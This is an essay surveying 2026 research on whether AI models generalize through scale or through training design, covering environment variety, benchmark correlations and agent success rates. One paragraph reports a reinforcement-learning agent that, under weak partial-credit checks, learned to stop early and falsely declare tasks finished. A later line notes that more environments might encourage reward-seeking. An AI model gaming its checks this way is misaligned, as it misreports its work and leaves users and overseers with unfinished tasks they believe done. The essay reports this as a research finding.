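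*CUA-Gym* (2026) varied the number of training environments while keeping the amount of data fixed. Agents that operate a computer learned by imitating 3,000 recorded attempts by a stronger model, drawn from either 10 environments or 80. The agents trained on 80 environments did modestly better. The study used imitation because repeating reinforcement learning for each setting would have cost too much.

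The kind of variety matters as well as the amount. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), robots practised with one object in up to 16 scenes, or with up to eight objects in one scene each. Practising in more scenes raised success in unseen scenes by 31 or 36.5 points, depending on the training method. But success with unseen objects fell below the starting level under both methods, and recovered under only one as the number of scenes grew. Compared with practising on eight objects, practising in eight scenes led to success that was 6.6 points higher in unseen scenes but 9.4 points lower with unseen objects.

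Robots are very different from language models, but the same could apply to coding. A company might add thousands of bug fixes from new projects to its training data without training its model to extend its own code over twenty requests.

### Quality and variety at earlier stages

The number of environments can also be misleading if many of them are faulty. The terminal-agent researchers found that more than 60% of the roughly 15,000 environments in an existing collection had at least one problem, such as a weak check or a description that didn't match the check. They kept about 3,500 and used them to train four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. On two benchmarks, the average gains from reinforcement learning were 106% and 30% larger than those other researchers had reported with the full collection. The two teams' set-ups differed slightly, but a smaller, cleaner collection can evidently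 be better than a larger one.

Bad checks can even widen the gap. In an early experiment on unfiltered environments, the team gave partial credit for passing some of the tests. The agent's scores improved on tasks like those in training but fell on outside benchmarks, because it had learned to stop early and declare the work finished. When the team began with supervised fine-tuning on a broader set of examples and left the reinforcement learning unchanged, scores on outside benchmarks rose.

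That broader set was nearly six times as large, so the improvement could have come from its size. The researchers also compared broad and narrow sets of 13,600 examples each. The models trained on these two sets scored about the same after fine-tuning, but the one trained on broad examples was well ahead after both went through reinforcement learning.

*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) supports this with a larger comparison. It fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on either varied or similar solutions, then gave both the same reinforcement learning. On environments that were covered in reinforcement learning but not in the solutions, the share of problems solved within eight attempts was 16.9 percentage points higher for the copy trained on varied solutions. In one comparison, this copy solved 1,133 problems that the other did not, and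 the other solved 53 that this copy did not. Varied solutions also helped at both sizes of Qwen3 tested.

Higher rewards during training don't reliably lead to better performance on outside benchmarks. In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026), a model trained on simple environments earned higher rewards throughout training than a model trained on combinations of them. The combinations were harder to learn but led to longer-lasting gains on outside benchmarks. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 20,000 artificial ones spread over four environments. The artificial problems improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's mathematics more, but the two sets differed in more than variety, so variety alone may not explain the result.

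### Making the model larger without changing the tasks

Fewer studies change only model size. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes close. It trained models with between 116,000 and 13 million parameters on recordings of robots working together in a simulated warehouse. When trained on the same recordings, larger models did better on both the training tasks and held-out tasks, as the scale hypothesis predicts.

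Performance on held-out tasks improved with larger models and with a greater variety of training tasks. Adding recordings of the same tasks improved performance only on those tasks. Even the largest of these models had less than a hundredth as many parameters as a small language model, so the results may not apply to language models.

Language models show hints of a similar effect of size. In Brittlebench, padding a question lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B by about 15 points more than that of Llama 3.3 70B, although the two models come from different releases. However, GPT-5 Nano handled new program inputs better than the larger GPT-5.2.

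Better training design helped at every model size researchers tried. More environments improved tool use in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and cleaner environments improved terminal agents with 2 to 27 billion. These gains at a given size suggest that scale is not the whole explanation. None of the studies shows whether the benefit persists in frontier models, where training may already be so broad that adding variety helps less.

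### FrontierMat and specialised training

Specialised training can make up for a large difference in scale on a single test. *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 330 expert-checked multiple-choice questions about the results of materials research. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7%, the best of the general-purpose models. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time, improved from 36.7% to 55.4% after the researchers trained it further.

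The two models are effectively tied, since the margin of error for GPT-6 Astra's score runs from 48.9% to 58.4%. OpenAI's model is presumably much larger.

Chen and colleagues trained their model without reinforcement learning. They continued its pre-training on about 11 billion tokens, mostly from materials papers, and then trained it to imitate 133,000 example answers. Finally, they used self-distillation, in which they gave a frozen copy of the model the evidence for a question and trained the model to match the copy's output without that evidence.

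No FrontierMat question or answer was in the training data, according to the paper, but the researchers used the benchmark to decide what to train on. Models had struggled most with questions that link a material's fine structure to its large-scale behaviour, so the training emphasised those links. This is an openly disclosed example of the practice Sutskever described. It produced some real skill, as the model gained 8.6 and 14.0 points on two other materials benchmarks. Its average on six general benchmarks rose only from 79.0% to 79.8%, and it lost 2.3 points on one of them.

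Part of the FrontierMat gain may come from greater caution. Many of the questions have several correct options. A model gets half marks for choosing only some of them, but nothing if it includes a wrong one. Four of the five general-purpose models chose every correct option plus at least one wrong option on 35% to 49% of these questions. GPT-6 Astra did so on 19%, and the specialised model on 5%.

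An experiment on a much smaller Qwen model (0.8 billion parameters) gives more support to the scale hypothesis. Self-distillation raised its accuracy on 513 other held-out questions from 35.9% to 59.4%, but its FrontierMat score rose only from 18.0% to 20.5%. The tests use different scoring rules, so the gains aren't exactly comparable, but most of the improvement did not carry over to FrontierMat. A similar recipe raised the 35-billion-parameter model's FrontierMat score to 55.4%, enough to catch up with a leading model.

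### Why scores on unrelated benchmarks rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the rest. Epoch AI relies on this pattern to combine 41 benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. If every skill needed its own training, one might instead expect a model to be excellent at some things and poor at others.

Epoch AI also compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. It was about 0.7 to 0.8 whether or not the two benchmarks tested the same kind of skill. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) likewise found strong positive correlations across 14 benchmarks and 39 models released from 2019 to 2025.

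A shared general ability would produce these correlations, but so would separate improvements in each subject over time. Suppose a company buys more mathematics problems and more coding environments every year. Its next three models score 30%, 50% and 70% in mathematics, and 40%, 55% and 75% in coding. Both tests rank the models in the same order, even if training in one subject never helps with the other. Epoch AI acknowledges that comparing models released years apart raises the correlations.

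Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls these possibilities the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it helps with all of them. In the contingent world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together because developers work on them all at once.

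The article uses principal component analysis to find evidence. This method finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that best capture the differences between models. The main component accounts for about half the variation and gives the leading benchmarks similar positive weights, as a measure of general capability would. Models score high on a weaker component, which is only borderline significant, if they are good at agent tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Several Claude models score highest on it.

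Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and those Claude models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world. It suggests that a better test would be to find an uncontaminated benchmark of some unusual skill and check whether scores on it follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what a company's models have been trained on, so they can't tell which skills are unusual for them.

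Models could have a general ability and still show a generalization gap. Correlations depend on how models' scores compare with one another, while the gap is the drop in each model's own score. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, every network lost accuracy, but the ranking barely changed.

### Whether more scale would be enough

Sutskever's view that a hundredfold increase in scale would help but not transform everything makes sense if the gap shrinks slowly as scale increases. If each tenfold increase removed a fifth of the remaining gap, a hundredfold increase would reduce a 14-point gap to about 9 points.

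According to Epoch AI's article, there is probably no limit in principle to covering every kind of task in training, so developers can keep raising all the scores as long as they can afford the data and compute. If the world is contingent, though, they must pay for every improvement on every benchmark, so progress depends on continued investment.

Epoch AI disagrees with Sutskever less sharply than it seems to, because he doubted more of the same recipe and Epoch AI describes one that keeps adding new kinds of task. In the experiments above, adding environments usually helped models with tasks they had not trained on, so developers may not have to train on every kind of task. They would still have to cover tasks that are hard to grade, and more environments might also encourage reward-seeking.

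Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The rejections show that success on short, checkable research tasks has not yet led to acceptable papers, but they don't measure how far the agents are behind a typical researcher, because reviewers reject many papers by people too.

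The design hypothesis offers a natural explanation for models' weaker performance on open-ended work, because reinforcement learning needs a score and such work rarely has one. The scale hypothesis can also explain it if open-ended work is harder and will need larger models.

OpenAI's data show that agents' success rates can vary widely by task within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated rate from August to mid-October was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) describes the other 75% of the code-writing tasks as failures, but some of them may have succeeded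 with a person's help.

A single overall level of ability can't explain this difference unless serving code is much harder. It may well be, because it has to be fast and fit into a large existing system. How easy the work is to check doesn't clearly explain the difference either. A program can test much of what serving code does, while deciding whether a training run has gone wrong often takes judgement.

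The share of tasks that agents completed without help also rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models may not account for the whole rise. The figures also don't separate the effect of larger models from that of better training.

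The mathematical results of 2026 are harder to explain if models are good only at problems like those they have practised. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve, in October. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. Nobody had solved either problem before, so the models can't have memorised the answers.

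Supporters of the design hypothesis can reply that mathematics suits this kind of training unusually well. Software can check a formal proof, so one success is enough even if hundreds of other attempts fail. A system that succeeded so rarely would be useless for serving customers or maintaining code. The proofs are therefore strong evidence of what models can do at their best, but weak evidence that models will do ordinary tasks reliably.

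Supporters of the scale hypothesis can point out that smaller models had not solved these problems, but the models that solved them may also have had better training. OpenAI has not published enough about those models' size or training to tell which mattered more.
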